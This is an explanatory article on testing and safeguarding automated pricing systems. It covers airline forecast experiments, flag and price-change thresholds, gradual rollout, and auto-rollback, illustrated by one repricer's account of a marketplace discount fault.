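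*Learning Choice Model Trees for Feature-Based Multi-Product Pricing* (2026) describes a randomised test of prices for airline extras. From December 2025 to May 2026, software chose at random at each login whether a customer saw new or standard seat prices. Customers who logged in twice could see both, so the measured difference is probably smaller than the real one.

### Why airlines may not know whether their changes help

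In *4 metrics for measuring airline revenue performance*, Bacon argues that most airlines adjust their demand forecasts for whole markets but don't test the changes on part of the network or review the results in a disciplined way. Most therefore don't know whether the changes bring in more revenue. This is the judgement of a consultant with 25 years in the business, who cites no survey.

Bacon's example is a test at United Airlines that its president, Scott Kirby, described in October 2016. Bookings were strong that July, and the airline divided its markets into three groups. It left the forecasts unchanged in the first group, doubled the forecast for local passengers (those not connecting to another flight) in the second, and raised the forecasts for both local and connecting passengers by 20 percent in the third. The groups' results differed by only 0.2 percent.

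Kirby and Bacon both take this as a sign of how complicated the system is. It may have responded only weakly to the forecasts, or the extra revenue from expensive tickets may have cancelled out the loss from empty seats. A small effect is plausible, because in simulations of another large US airline, inflating the forecasts by more than half raised revenue by less than 1 percent. But the 0.2 percent figure has no margin of error, so the effect could have been larger. An analyst reviewing one of these markets would still have seen a doubled forecast and could easily have assumed that it mattered.

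### Stopping, releasing gradually and rolling back

Finding a fault is of little use if the prices stay live while people look for the cause. Software can stop a batch of changes when there are too many flags, even if no single flag looks serious.

In the shop with 10,000 products, a fault took 1 dollar off every price and the number of flags rose from 27 to 64 a day. If flags occur independently, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 5 (the square root of 27), so 64 is about 7 standard deviations above normal. A rule that stops all price changes after the 43rd flag in a day would have halted the software during the fault, and would seldom halt it by chance.

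The number of price changes can also trigger a review. If the software needs approval to cut more than 100 prices by over half in an hour, a fault like the one that priced thousands of items at a penny stops after 100. The rule has to run separately from the repricer, or the same fault may disable it. Real events will also trigger the rule. The number of fare changes across the airline industry rose as much as fourfold in 2026 for genuine reasons, and an airline that froze its fares every time would sell at outdated prices.

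Gradual release limits the damage from new software or a new pricing rule. The firm applies it to a few products, checks the results, and then extends it. Suppose 10,000 products bring in 2 million dollars a day, and a new rule sets prices 2 percent too low. If sales don't change and prices vary independently by 10 percent, as before, the results are:

| Products using the new rule | Loss per day | Size of the fault in the average |
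|---|---|---|
| 100 | $400 | 2 standard errors |
| 1,000 | $4,000 | 6 standard errors |
| 10,000 | $40,000 | 20 standard errors |

A trial with 100 products would expose a misplaced decimal point but could easily miss a 2 percent fault. With 1,000 products, the shop would find the smaller fault on the first day and take a tenth of the full loss.

During a release, the firm can also have the software restore the old version automatically. Spotify's *What is an Auto-Rollback?* (2026) defines this as a rollback that starts when a chosen measure crosses a preset threshold, which cuts the response time from minutes or hours to seconds. For prices, the measure could be the average margin or the number of sales below cost.

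Engineer Rodion Larin describes such a system in HackerNoon's *The Risk Engineering Behind a 1 Million SKU Automated Pricing Engine*. The repricer he designed for marketplace sellers makes 500,000 price updates a day for more than a million products. One marketplace, without notice, began requiring sellers to cancel a discount with a zero instead of an empty value, and its system misread the discounts of about 15 percent of the sellers. According to Larin, the repricer's checks detected unusual price differences, froze further changes, switched to fallback prices and restored the last safe batch.

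The system also adds up the possible loss over all of a seller's products, using

stock × (cost − new price) × expected speed of sale

Suppose a fault prices 10,000 products 1 dollar below cost, with 100 of each in stock, and a fifth of the stock will sell before anyone can act. The firm would lose only 20 dollars on each product, too little to trigger a review, but 200,000 dollars in total, so a limit on the total would block the batch. The formula counts only sales below cost, so it would miss 500 toasters mispriced at 30 dollars instead of 40 if 30 dollars still covers their cost.

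Larin reports that incidents fell from 3 percent to 0.1 percent as the system developed, but does not say what these are percentages of. Losses from the discount fault could have reached six figures, and Larin says the company contained them but gives no amount. This is the designer's own account, so it is better evidence of how to build these safeguards than of how well they work.

A post on DEV Community, a website for programmers, describes what appears to be the same system. According to the post, it releases changes first to low-risk categories and products with little stock, and never starts with fast sellers, products with large stocks or promotions. This order keeps early losses small, but a fault that affects only promotions will not appear until late in the release, when more money is at stake.

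Rollback can't recover goods that customers have already received. The firm also has to freeze the faulty software before rolling back prices, and exempt the restored prices from any percentage limit that would block them. The last saved price may no longer be right, for instance if a supplier has raised its own price since.
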